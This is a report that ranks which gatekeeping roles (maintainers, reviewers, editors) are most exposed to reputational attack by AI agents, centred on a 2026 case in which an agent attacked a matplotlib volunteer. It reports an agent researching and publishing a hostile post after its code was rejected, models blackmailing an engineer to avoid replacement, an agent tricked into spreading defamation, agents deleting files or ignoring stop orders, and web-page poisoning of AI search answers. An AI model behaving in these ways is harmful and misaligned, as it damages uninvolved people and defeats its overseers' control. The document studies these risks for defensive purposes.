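# Which gatekeeping roles are most exposed to AI-driven reputational attack

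## AI agents, gatekeepers and the attack on a matplotlib volunteer

A gatekeeper decides whether to accept someone else's work. Software maintainers do this with proposed changes to a program, Wikipedia editors with articles, peer reviewers with papers, and journalists and independent evaluators with the claims that companies and researchers make. Almost all of this work used to come from people, but some now comes from AI agents. In February 2026, one of these agents published an attack on a matplotlib volunteer who had rejected its code.

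An AI agent is a language model set up to act by itself over many steps, with accounts and tools such as web search and publishing. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. OpenClaw, the program behind the February case, requires very little of an operator. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) describes it as an agent built by a single developer, Peter Steinberger, that people install on their own machines. The software is free, and it connects a language model of the operator's choice to chat apps and to the tools on the computer. A chatbot stops when the user closes the window, but an OpenClaw agent has its own files and memory and keeps running whether or not anyone is talking to it, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an explainer from Northeastern University. The project's first code dates from 25 November 2025. By 15 February 2026 it had 196,000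 stars, a rough measure of interest, on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

Each OpenClaw agent takes its character from SOUL.md, a text file in ordinary English that both the operator and the agent can edit.

A reputational attack is a set of claims about a named person, published or sent privately, that are meant to discredit or pressure that person. The claims may be true, false or misleading. The definition includes true claims because an accurate fact, dug up and framed with enough hostility, can discredit or pressure someone as effectively as an invented one. The February attack used both accurate and invented claims.

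### The refusal and the attack post

Matplotlib is the usual library for drawing charts in Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, helps maintain it as a volunteer. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on the case, Shambaugh (2026) describes a surge of poor contributions that people had produced with coding agents. The maintainers had responded by requiring that any new code have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change.

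On 10 February 2026 a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, which called itself MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) to replace one way of stacking arrays of numbers with a faster one in three files. The text of the request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cites speed-ups of 24% and 36% and attributes both figures to the issue (an entry in the project's task list) it addressed. Shambaugh had written that issue. He explains in the second post that he had spotted the improvement, worked out the solution and run the benchmarks, which took him longer than making the change would have. He deliberately left the change for someone else because the project reserves small, low-stakes jobs like this for beginners learning how to contribute.

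The account's website identified its owner as an OpenClaw agent, and Shambaugh closed the request with a note that the issue was for human contributors.

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) is the agent's log of what it did next. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, and found at least seven accepted changes that also improved speed, one of them by 25%. It used this to allege hypocrisy, arguing that the project had merged that change but closed the agent's request, which offered a 36% gain by Shambaugh's own measurement. The agent wrote the attack post, published it on its website and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. One lesson it recorded was "Research is weaponizable". Its next steps included watching for Shambaugh's response, considering an appeal to the other maintainers, and documenting later incidents to build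 a case for the rights of AI contributors.

The post was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's full name in its title. It accused him of prejudice and discrimination, and attributed his decision to insecurity, claiming that a machine had threatened his sense of his own worth and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, the post also presented invented details as fact, and the agent had searched the wider internet for personal information to use against him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) reproduces the accompanying comment, which told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder."

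Shambaugh replied at length in the public thread. Personal attacks would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he held off on banning the agent's account to see how the situation developed. The agent then apologised in the thread and in a new blog post, but it left the attack post up and kept sending code to other projects. Shambaugh published his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on 12 February. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of AI failures, reprinted it and filed the case as Incident 1373. The press also covered the case, and one report included invented quotations.

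The attack failed to pressure the maintainers into merging the code. In later discussion, they decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth accepting from anyone. That does not fully answer the agent's complaint, since Shambaugh had closed the request because of who sent it, before any technical review. The attack was more successful at persuading readers. Shambaugh gives no count, but his impression is that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. A stranger who sees only the attack post has no quick way to check it, and most people will not read a thread about array functions to find out who was right.

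### The operator and the personality file

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes in the fourth post, the operator describes the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator rotated between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent had instructions to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them, open pull requests, check its own mentions on a schedule and blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

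The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" is apparently missing, since the denials around it make no sense otherwise. The operator says they responded to the agent's report of the hostile reaction only by telling it to act more professionally. Their apology to Shambaugh was conditional, beginning "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* records. The operator gave no reason for letting the agent run for six more days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its account went quiet.

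The statement came with the SOUL.md file, which opens by telling the agent that it is important and a "scientific programming God". The file then tells it to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech, and not stand down or let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it forbids being an asshole and leaking private material, and allows everything else. It contains none of the tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. Shambaugh thinks this ordinariness is the most remarkable thing about the file, and he has a point, because anyone could write one like it in ten minutes without meaning harm.

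Much of MJ Rathbun's *SOUL.md* follows the default template that every new OpenClaw user gets. Both call for opinions and resourcefulness, and both invite the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is. The current template adds an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. An agent that obeyed this instruction would have had to ask before publishing, but MJ Rathbun's file doesn't include it.

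### Who was behind the post

People argued from the first day over whether a person had ordered the attack. The best physical evidence is the account's activity log. Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's actions on GitHub using a method sent to him by a reader, Robert Lehmann. He found that the agent had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack post appeared eight hours in. No single person sat at a keyboard for 59 hours, so the log is strong evidence that software was doing the routine work, but it is much weaker evidence about the attack itself. Shambaugh told the actuary Jim Weiss in a March 2026 interview that the post took up only an hour or two of the stretch, and that someone could have been steering for part of the time (Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*).

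In the fourth post Shambaugh put odds on three accounts.

He thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, with no instruction, review or approval from its operator. The blog and the account already existed, and the agent could do every step through the command-line tool it used all day. The research and long posts appeared too quickly for a person working by hand, and they contained invented facts of the kind language models produce. Their style was plainly a model's, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes, a wandering argument and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be unusual for a troll. There was also little reason to expect beforehand that the post would attract attention.

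Within that 75%, he leaves open how the file became so combative. The operator may have written it more or less as it stands, and the misspelt lines ("Your a scientific programming God!") read like a person's. Or the agent may have made it combative through its own edits. Other lines read like a model's, and the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added. The agent had used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, early on and may have picked something up there. Shambaugh's best guess is a mixture of a few provocative lines from the operator, some self-editing, and very loose supervision.

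Shambaugh puts a 20% probability on the operator having ordered the attack, or having seen it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, nobody can verify their statement, and the SOUL.md file could be fabricated. The only logs are the public ones on GitHub. The operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, waited six days to speak, and may have wanted attention or amusement. Someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story took off. That would be a motive, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists.

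The remaining 5% is the probability that a human posed as an agent or used a chatbot by hand. Nothing like the attack had happened before, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that people pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

Sceptics considered the second account much more likely. Willison thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but pointed out that a person could easily tell an agent to do it while keeping full control. In a comment on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a short notice of the case by the security writer Bruce Schneier, a reader named Daniel Feenberg argued that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that a person is to blame in any event. Shambaugh had argued in support of his view that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse a request for such a post on their own websites.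 A reader commenting on his second post objected that no operator would phrase the request that way, but would ask for an emotional response to discrimination and get one.

The sceptics have identified the weak point in the case that the agent acted without instruction. Most of Shambaugh's evidence shows that a model wrote the text, which hardly anyone disputes, and a model writes in the same style and at the same speed whether or not someone has told it to. The evidence that no one told it to is weaker: the operator's word, the lack of further attacks, and a comment by the agent that it received guidance only afterwards. Shambaugh himself calls that comment confused and advises against relying on it. "More likely than not", as he put it to Weiss, seems about right, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 75%.

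Whether an operator ordered the attack or the agent acted unprompted makes little difference to the person attacked, as Shambaugh has said repeatedly. Either an operator can now order a researched, personal attack with a short message, or an agent can produce one when somebody gets in its way. The distinction matters more for forecasting such attacks. Unprompted attacks should grow with the number of loosely supervised agents, while ordered ones depend on how many people hold a grudge and have the tools.

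### What left Shambaugh open to it

Shambaugh was unpaid, so he could have quit without losing income. His GitHub handle is his own name, and the agent could search years of his public contributions with two commands. The rule he applied belonged to the whole project, and another maintainer helped explain it in the thread. But Shambaugh closed the request alone, so only his name appeared next to the decision, and the agent treated the project's policy as evidence of his character. The thread was public, so the agent could post its link directly beneath his refusal.

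Shambaugh also had no employer behind his decision. If an employee had turned down a supplier, the company might have issued a statement, called a lawyer, or reassigned the file. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own rebuttal. He publicly appealed for help with the forensics and negotiated alone with an operator he could not identify. Weiss writes that he lost a tremendous amount of privacy by going public.

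Shambaugh was also lucky, as he says himself. He knew from the start that he was probably dealing with an agent, so he never feared that an obsessive stranger might turn up in person. He already understood how OpenClaw worked, and he had removed his details from data brokers, frozen his credit reports and limited what he posted under his real name. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. He told Weiss that he didn't consider the post libellous, that it hadn't bothered him personally, and that he was keener on volunteering than before. At the end of his first post, preserved in the AI Incident Database, he called the attack ineffectual but said he thought the same thing would work today against the right person. The case shows how exposed a volunteer can be, but it is much weaker evidence of how much harm an attack does, because Shambaugh was unusually hard to harm.

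More volunteers are moving into the position of having to refuse AI agents' work. On 23 February, less than two weeks after the attack, a contributor to NuttX, an open-source operating system, called a vote on copying matplotlib's AI policy word for word. Jehudi, another participant, wanted softer wording that would allow good work by agents. Either version would still require volunteers to reject contributions from some operators' agents.

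Who needs protecting depends on both who is most exposed and whose departure would matter most. Exposure is how much a person in a given role can expect to lose personally in a year of such attacks. How much a departure matters depends on what work would go undone, and for how long. If Shambaugh had quit, matplotlib would have lost an experienced reviewer, but the other core developers would have carried on and no check on any AI company would have lapsed. Someone who tests new AI models for dangerous behaviour might have a salary, a legal department and no public record of individual decisions, and so seem quite safe by comparison. But if only a handful of people can do that work, a single resignation could leave some tests undone for months.

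## How to score a role's exposure

When reputational attacks follow refusals, as the one on Shambaugh did, a person's exposure over a year is the product of five factors:

*E* = *N* × *a* × *p* × *d* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of times a year the person refuses AI-produced work, *a* is the chance that someone can trace a refusal to them by name, and *p* is the chance that a traced refusal draws an attack. *d* is the damage from an attack, in hours or money, and *c* is the share of that damage that other people or organisations bear.

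Risk analysts in other fields build estimates in much the same way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. The exposure score includes an extra term, 1 − *c*, because it covers only what the gatekeeper personally loses.

### The procedure

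1. Pick a typical person in the role and count their refusals over a year (*N*). For a maintainer these are closed pull requests, and for a reviewer rejected papers. For a journalist or evaluator they are published findings that reject a claim. Nobody can always tell whether AI produced something, so write down the rule used to decide. A project can lower *N* by closing a channel. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, give the example of curl, a data-transfer tool, which shut its bug-report programme on the HackerOne platform after poor AI reports made sorting them unsustainable.

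2. Take twenty or so past refusals and ask a stranger to name the person responsible, using only public records. The share they get right is *a*. For Shambaugh's refusal it was 1. Anonymity lowers *a*, and so does issuing decisions in a team's name.

3. Divide the known attacks by the number of traced refusals to get *p*. Attacks leave some trace: *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of AI incidents gathered from public posts, includes the matplotlib case. But nobody counts the traced refusals that lead to nothing, so *p* stays unknown for now.

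4. Add up what an attack costs in total, before anyone shares it (*d*). Hours spent on a rebuttal are the easy part. Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping point*, surveyed 641 women in public life in 119 countries about online violence of all kinds. About 24% reported a diagnosis of, or treatment for, anxiety or depression linked to it, and 19% said they censored themselves at work. The survey is no guide to how much harm an AI agent's post does, but it is a good list of what to include.

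5. Ask people who have come under attack who did the work afterwards and who paid (*c*). An employer, a union or an insurer raises *c*. Shambaugh wrote his own rebuttal, so his was close to zero.

Shields that lower *a* work differently from shields that raise *c*. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) makes a similar distinction in Open FAIR, a standard for measuring information risk, between controls that make losses less frequent and controls that make them smaller. An anonymous reviewer is rarely attacked but may have no help once someone learns their name. A staff editor may be attacked constantly and lose little each time. A lawyer can lower *d* by getting a false post taken down early, and an employer can raise *c* by paying the lawyer's fee.

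Protecting one kind of target may also send attackers to another, as LaTourrette and Willis (2007) warn in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. For example, if a conference hides its reviewers' names, an AI agent may instead attack the area chair, the volunteer who oversees those reviewers and recommends which papers to accept.

### An example with invented numbers

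Every number in this table is invented, and *p* is the same for all three people.

| | Volunteer maintainer | Anonymous reviewer | Staff editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals a year (*N*) | 50 | 6 | 200 |
| Chance of tracing one (*a*) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a traced one draws an attack (*p*) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Damage per attack (*d*) | 40 hours | 60 hours | 40 hours |
| Share others bear (*c*) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
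| Expected attacks a year (*N* × *a* × *p*) | 0.5 | 0.003 | 1 |
| Exposure (*E*) | 20 hours | 11 minutes | 8 hours |

The editor faces twice as many attacks as the maintainer but loses less than half as much time to them, because the editor's employer handles most of the work.

The value of 0.01 for *p* is a guess, and a different guess would change every figure in the bottom row. If *p* were a hundred times smaller, the maintainer would lose 12 minutes a year and the editor about 5. The maintainer's exposure would still be 2.5 times the editor's, because *p* cancels in the ratio. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes more generally that a factor with the same value for every risk does not affect their order.

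If *p* differs between roles, it no longer cancels. The editor overtakes the maintainer once the editor's *p* is more than 2.5 times the maintainer's. The reviewer would need a *p* 44 times the editor's to overtake the editor, and 111 times the maintainer's to overtake the maintainer. If the maintainer's *p* is 0.01, the reviewer can't overtake the maintainer, because the reviewer's *p* would have to exceed 1. So on these numbers the reviewer's last place is fairly secure, but the order of the other two depends on a difference in *p* that could easily exist.

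One reason to expect *p* to differ between roles is that *N* includes refusals of two kinds of AI-produced work. Some comes from agents that have their own accounts and publishing tools, and some from people who pasted in a chatbot's text. An editor who mostly turns down pasted text could have a quite different *p* from a maintainer who mostly turns down agents.

Attackers also do research. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the example of an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. An analyst who knows only these figures would predict B every time, but an attacker who can find out in advance whether B will work would switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't.

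The comparison with AI agents is loose, since MJ Rathbun did not pick Shambaugh from a list of targets. But it did search his record before writing, and an agent that finds nothing to use might give up. If so, *p* would be higher for people with long public histories. Brown and Cox recommend planning for the whole range of probabilities that fit what the defender knows. The reversal figures make that manageable, because a scorer who can't estimate *p* may still be able to judge whether a 2.5-fold difference is believable.

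### Objections to multiplying

The formula closely resembles one that US homeland security analysts have used for years, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that this formula could misdirect spending on protection. Replying to a defender of the approach, Brown and Cox wrote in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms, and that these correlations can reverse the ranking.

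The invented example can produce such a reversal. Suppose one editor in five would lose 160 hours to an attack and the rest would lose 10 hours each. The average is still 40. Now suppose agents attack only the vulnerable fifth, at five times the usual rate, so that *p* still averages 0.01. The average editor's exposure is then 32 hours instead of 8, and editors rank above maintainers although none of the averages in the table has changed. The remedy is to split a role into groups whenever the people most likely to be attacked are also those an attack would hurt most.

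This kind of formula also has some support. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged that treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence is a suitable way to break it into parts. That is a weaker claim than saying the parts can simply be multiplied, and the two positions are compatible. Splitting exposure into five factors shows where evidence is missing. Multiplying them gives a score that is good enough for comparing roles whose scores are far apart, but of little use when the scores are close.

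Ranking is also the only use in which *p* cancels. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a shield needs to know at least how high *p* must be to justify the cost. LaTourrette and Willis couldn't say how much terrorism a proposed rule on identity documents at US land borders would prevent, so they calculated how much it had to prevent to cover its cost. It had to reduce expected losses by 7% to 13%, or by twice that if the risk was half what they had assumed.

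The same calculation works for the maintainer. Suppose legal cover costs the equivalent of five hours a year and raises *c* from 0 to 0.5. The cover would then save 1,000 × *p* hours a year, so it is worth buying if more than 1 in 200 traced refusals leads to an attack.

### High, medium and low

Many organisations would skip the arithmetic and rate each factor high, medium or low. Krisper lists 24 problems with such ratings and recommends giving them up. In one of his examples, one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard rates the first as medium and the second as high, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week.

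Adding scores causes a similar problem for the three invented roles. Suppose low scores 1, medium 2 and high 3, where medium means 20 to 100 refusals, 20 to 50 hours of damage, and the middle third of the scale for *a* and for the share of damage that the person bears. The maintainer then totals 10, and the editor and the reviewer total 8 each, even though the editor's exposure is 44 times the reviewer's. The totals match because the reviewer's 60 hours of damage score high, which offsets how rarely an attack happens.

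Ratings are quick and easier to read than a page of decimals. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, reports that people using a redesigned grid, with cells that grow as the risk increases, answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. This tests whether people can read the grid, but a grid can be easy to read even when its ratings are wrong.

A better argument for ratings is that made-up decimals look like knowledge. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) advises against basing decisions on its exact figures for now, but includes them so that experts can find out exactly where they disagree. With ratings alone, two people who both rate damage as "high" may never discover that one means 60 hours and the other 600.

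Using ranges removes most of the false precision. If the maintainer's *d* is anywhere from 20 to 80 hours and the editor's *c* is anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the maintainer's exposure is 10 to 40 hours and the editor's is 4 to 16. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell which of the two roles is more exposed, but both are far above the reviewer's 11 minutes. Calling the reviewer's exposure "low" is then harmless, because the label is based on a number.

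### Ways the scoring goes wrong

The easiest mistake to make is counting the same protection twice. A reviewer's anonymity should lower *a* but not *p*. Agents rarely attack people they can't name, but *p* is scored on the assumption that someone has already traced the refusal to the reviewer.

In layer of protection analysis, which chemical engineers use to judge whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident, each safeguard counts only if it works independently of the others. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes organisations that split one shutdown system into two on paper to lower the calculated chance of failure, although both halves relied on the same controller.

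An employer's lawyers and its insurance policy can be related in the same way. If the lawyers absorb 80% of the damage and the insurer absorbs 80% of the remainder, *c* is 0.96 and the editor's exposure is 1.6 hours. If there is a one-in-four chance that the employer won't back the editor, and the editor would then lose both shields, *c* averages 0.72 and exposure is 11.2 hours. Two signs of double counting are that the same fact is the reason for two adjustments, or that one manager's decision could remove two shields.

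Multiplying *p* by *d* can also hide a rare, severe attack. The maintainer's exposure is 20 hours a year whether *p* is 0.01 and *d* is 40 hours, or *p* is 0.0001 and *d* is 4,000 hours. In the first case the maintainer loses a working week every other year on average, and in the second they have a one-in-200 chance each year of losing about two years of full-time work.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of the field, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) call "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They define risk as a full list of what can happen, how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Murray and colleagues likewise suggest modelling extreme damage from cyberattacks separately. A journalist and community organiser quoted by Posetti and colleagues resigned under pressure from online abuse and was living on rice porridge. An average over mostly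 mild cases would barely reflect the harm to her. If one more case could double the average, the score needs a second figure, such as the yearly chance of losing more than 500 hours.

Some protections exist only on paper. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a safeguard that nobody maintains and tests. In their data from several plants, pressure-relief valves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, but about 1% to 4% of the time someone had left a shut-off valve next to them closed, despite a tag marking it as sealed open.

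Help for people under attack can go unused too. In the survey by Posetti and colleagues, 25% of the women had reported online violence to the police and 15% had taken legal action. Among journalists the figures were 22% and 14%. Some of the others may not have needed to, and calling the police is different from calling an employer's lawyer, but it would be rash to assume that everyone entitled to help asks for it. If the editor's cover absorbs 80% of the damage and only one editor in four uses it, *c* averages 0.2. The editor's exposure is then 32 hours, well above the maintainer's. A quick check is to ask who last used the protection and what happened. If nobody knows, *c* should be close to zero.

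Finally, a scorer can easily mistake visibility for vulnerability. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard from a risk with the example of an ocean, which is much more dangerous to cross in a rowboat than in the *Queen Elizabeth*. Similarly, a well-known editor is visible, but a legal department makes the editor less vulnerable. If a scorer has made this mistake, deleting *d* and *c* will leave the ranking unchanged. In the invented example, deleting them moves the editor from second place to first.

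Public records of attacks make the same error more likely, because they depend on victims going public. Shambaugh wrote four posts about his case. Someone whose employer privately received a damaging email, and who told nobody, will not appear in any collection of public posts.

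## Estimating how often agents attack and how much harm it does

Estimating *p*, the chance that a traced refusal draws an attack, requires counts of both attacks and refusals. Nobody has made either count, but three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, have counted reports of AI misbehaviour more broadly. For *Scheming in the wild*, they collected 3,391,950 posts published on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They were looking for transcripts, meaning records of what an AI system had written or done.

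A cheap language model discarded about 95% of the posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, which the researchers define as covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer doesn't share. Behaviour could also score if it was only covert or only at odds with what the user wanted. A 5 required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that an ordinary mistake did not easily explain, and an 8 required severe or clearly strategic behaviour. Two people rated 52 of the posts as a check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings matched each other at 0.70, and Claude's matched their joint rating at 0.77.

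895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 separate incidents. Of these, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6 and 29 scored 7. Only the matplotlib attack scored 8, and none scored 9.

The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming can't explain the whole increase. Growth in the number of agents could explain it, since OpenClaw and several other agent products came out during those five months. If so, gatekeepers will see more attacks because they refuse more agents, even if *p* stays the same.

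Very few of the incidents were attacks on outsiders. Typically an agent deleted its user's files, ignored an instruction to stop, or presented invented results as real. The researchers describe about two dozen incidents individually to illustrate types of behaviour. Only one of these, the matplotlib case, involved an agent attacking a named person outside the conversation.

The method was likely to miss such attacks, though. Under the scoring rules, a post without a transcript should get zero, and the target of an attack rarely has a transcript because the agent's records are on the operator's machine. The rules also exclude deliberate misuse, so an attack that an operator ordered would not count. One attack in 698 incidents is therefore a poor guide to what share of agents' misbehavior consists of attacks.

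Nobody seems to keep a register specifically for attacks by agents. On 14 November 2026 Matias (2026), who studies online behaviour at Cornell University, asked on Mastodon for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and whether anyone was collecting them. He linked to only one case, Shambaugh's, which was then nine months old. General catalogues such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, and *Scheming in the wild* found that the database held only a small fraction of the incidents posted on X.

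### Laboratory evidence

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) persuaded an agent to defame a fictional person. They set up six OpenClaw agents with their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. After those two weeks, Shapira posed as the owner of Ash, an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and told it that a man called Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther.

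Shapira told Ash to warn all its contacts and to ask other agents to write about the man on Moltbook. Ash emailed its full mailing list and some people who weren't on it. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several participants were asking Shapira about the message.

The test shows that someone other than the agent or its operator can start an attack. A person with a grudge against a gatekeeper could use a stranger's agent, and the evidence would wrongly point to the stranger.

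The Ash case does not help us estimate *p*, because Ash was following an explicit order, nobody had refused its work, and this was a single trial. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they happen. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. In a separate test, an agent refused to post a fake system update on Moltbook after decoding a hidden part of the message, which told other agents to spread a false warning about a data wipe.

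The agents also seldom acted on their own initiative, even when their owners told them to act independently. In one exception, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that Shapira was trying to trick them both into revealing how their systems were set up. The warning was accurate, but an agent could pass on a mistaken judgement about a person in the same way.

Earlier laboratory evidence comes from Anthropic's blackmail experiments, described in Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025). Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. Of the 16 models Anthropic tested from several developers, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used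 blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

These experiments resemble an attack on a gatekeeper in that a model found personal information about someone who stood in its way and used it against them. But Anthropic deliberately limited the models' options to failure or harm, whereas an agent whose code a maintainer has rejected can improve the code, ask another maintainer or try a different project. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people". That doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast.

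Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the same test. In a longer version, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. When Claude had to act by itself, it tended to behave as AIs do in the text it had first learned from, including science fiction.

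Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked just as well on the test and better on a broader assessment.

This should make unprompted attacks by agents running on newer Claude models less likely, but it is unclear by how much. In one of the tests by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. OpenClaw agents usually have their own names and personalities, so results for a model acting as Claude may not fully carry over. Operators can also choose models from other companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Anthropic acknowledges that its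 audits can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by Claude. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call the matplotlib attack a real-world warning sign, but they advise caution about the failure rates in their own newer experiments because they were searching for failures.

### How a single hostile page does damage

Part of *d*, the damage from an attack, is the time the target spends dealing with it. The rest depends on who comes across the claims later and believes them. An attack is easier to find in the search results for a volunteer, which might otherwise contain only a GitHub profile and an old conference talk, than among the thousands of pages about a famous person.

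Shambaugh has described how this could cost someone a job. In his example, reported in The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, a personnel department screens applicants with an AI that finds the attack post and labels him a prejudiced hypocrite. *AI Gossip* (2025), a philosophical paper on what chatbots tell people about other people, raises the same worry about the technology journalist Kevin Roose. A future employer might have taken the hostile things chatbots said about him seriously if he had not written about them publicly. Both cases are hypothetical, but they depend on an AI search tool repeating a claim from one unreliable page, which is easy to test.

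In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a false article on his own little-visited website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also invented some traffic police officers famous for their hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI summary gave two of their names and described their skills. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the hot dog topic was easy to dominate because almost nobody had ever searched for it. Most volunteers' names are probably also rarely searched and easy to dominate.

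Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. A data void is a topic with little or no reliable material on the web. The researchers published 56 pages, each containing a made-up claim about a different topic, such as that small aircraft are always red. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31% used the planted page or linked to it.

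The website hosting a planted page had the most effect on whether the page turned up in answers. Pages on a site more than six years old turned up in 56% of answers. On new sites, the figure was 29% when the researchers had submitted the pages to Google and zero when they had left search engines to find them. Only 40 of the 149 answers that drew on a planted page expressed any doubt about it. For pages that the researchers had got into Google's index, about 30% of all answers repeated the invented claim without a warning. Sceptical questions produced more warnings but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

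An agent that posts an attack on a new blog may therefore reach nobody through AI search. This gives the target only limited protection, because submitting a page to Google is routine and an agent can also post on an established site. People who share the link in outrage may also help search engines find it.

The 30% figure is probably too high for the typical gatekeeper. Guerra and colleagues did not test claims about named people, and their questions already contained the invented term or claim. An employer who types in only a name will also get any real pages about that person. The figure is more relevant to someone who has heard a rumour and asks an AI tool whether it is true, or to a target with almost no online presence. Results also varied widely between topics, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. If names vary as much, many targets would notice nothing, while a few would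 find the accusation in most answers about them.

AI developers have worked more on a related problem, in which a model invents an accusation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how people and companies respond to AI incidents, includes the case of a Norwegian man. ChatGPT falsely stated that he had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. He complained to the Norwegian data protection authority with the help of noyb, a digital rights group. ChatGPT now searches current news articles for information, which should reduce such inventions, but searching can also bring planted pages into its answers.

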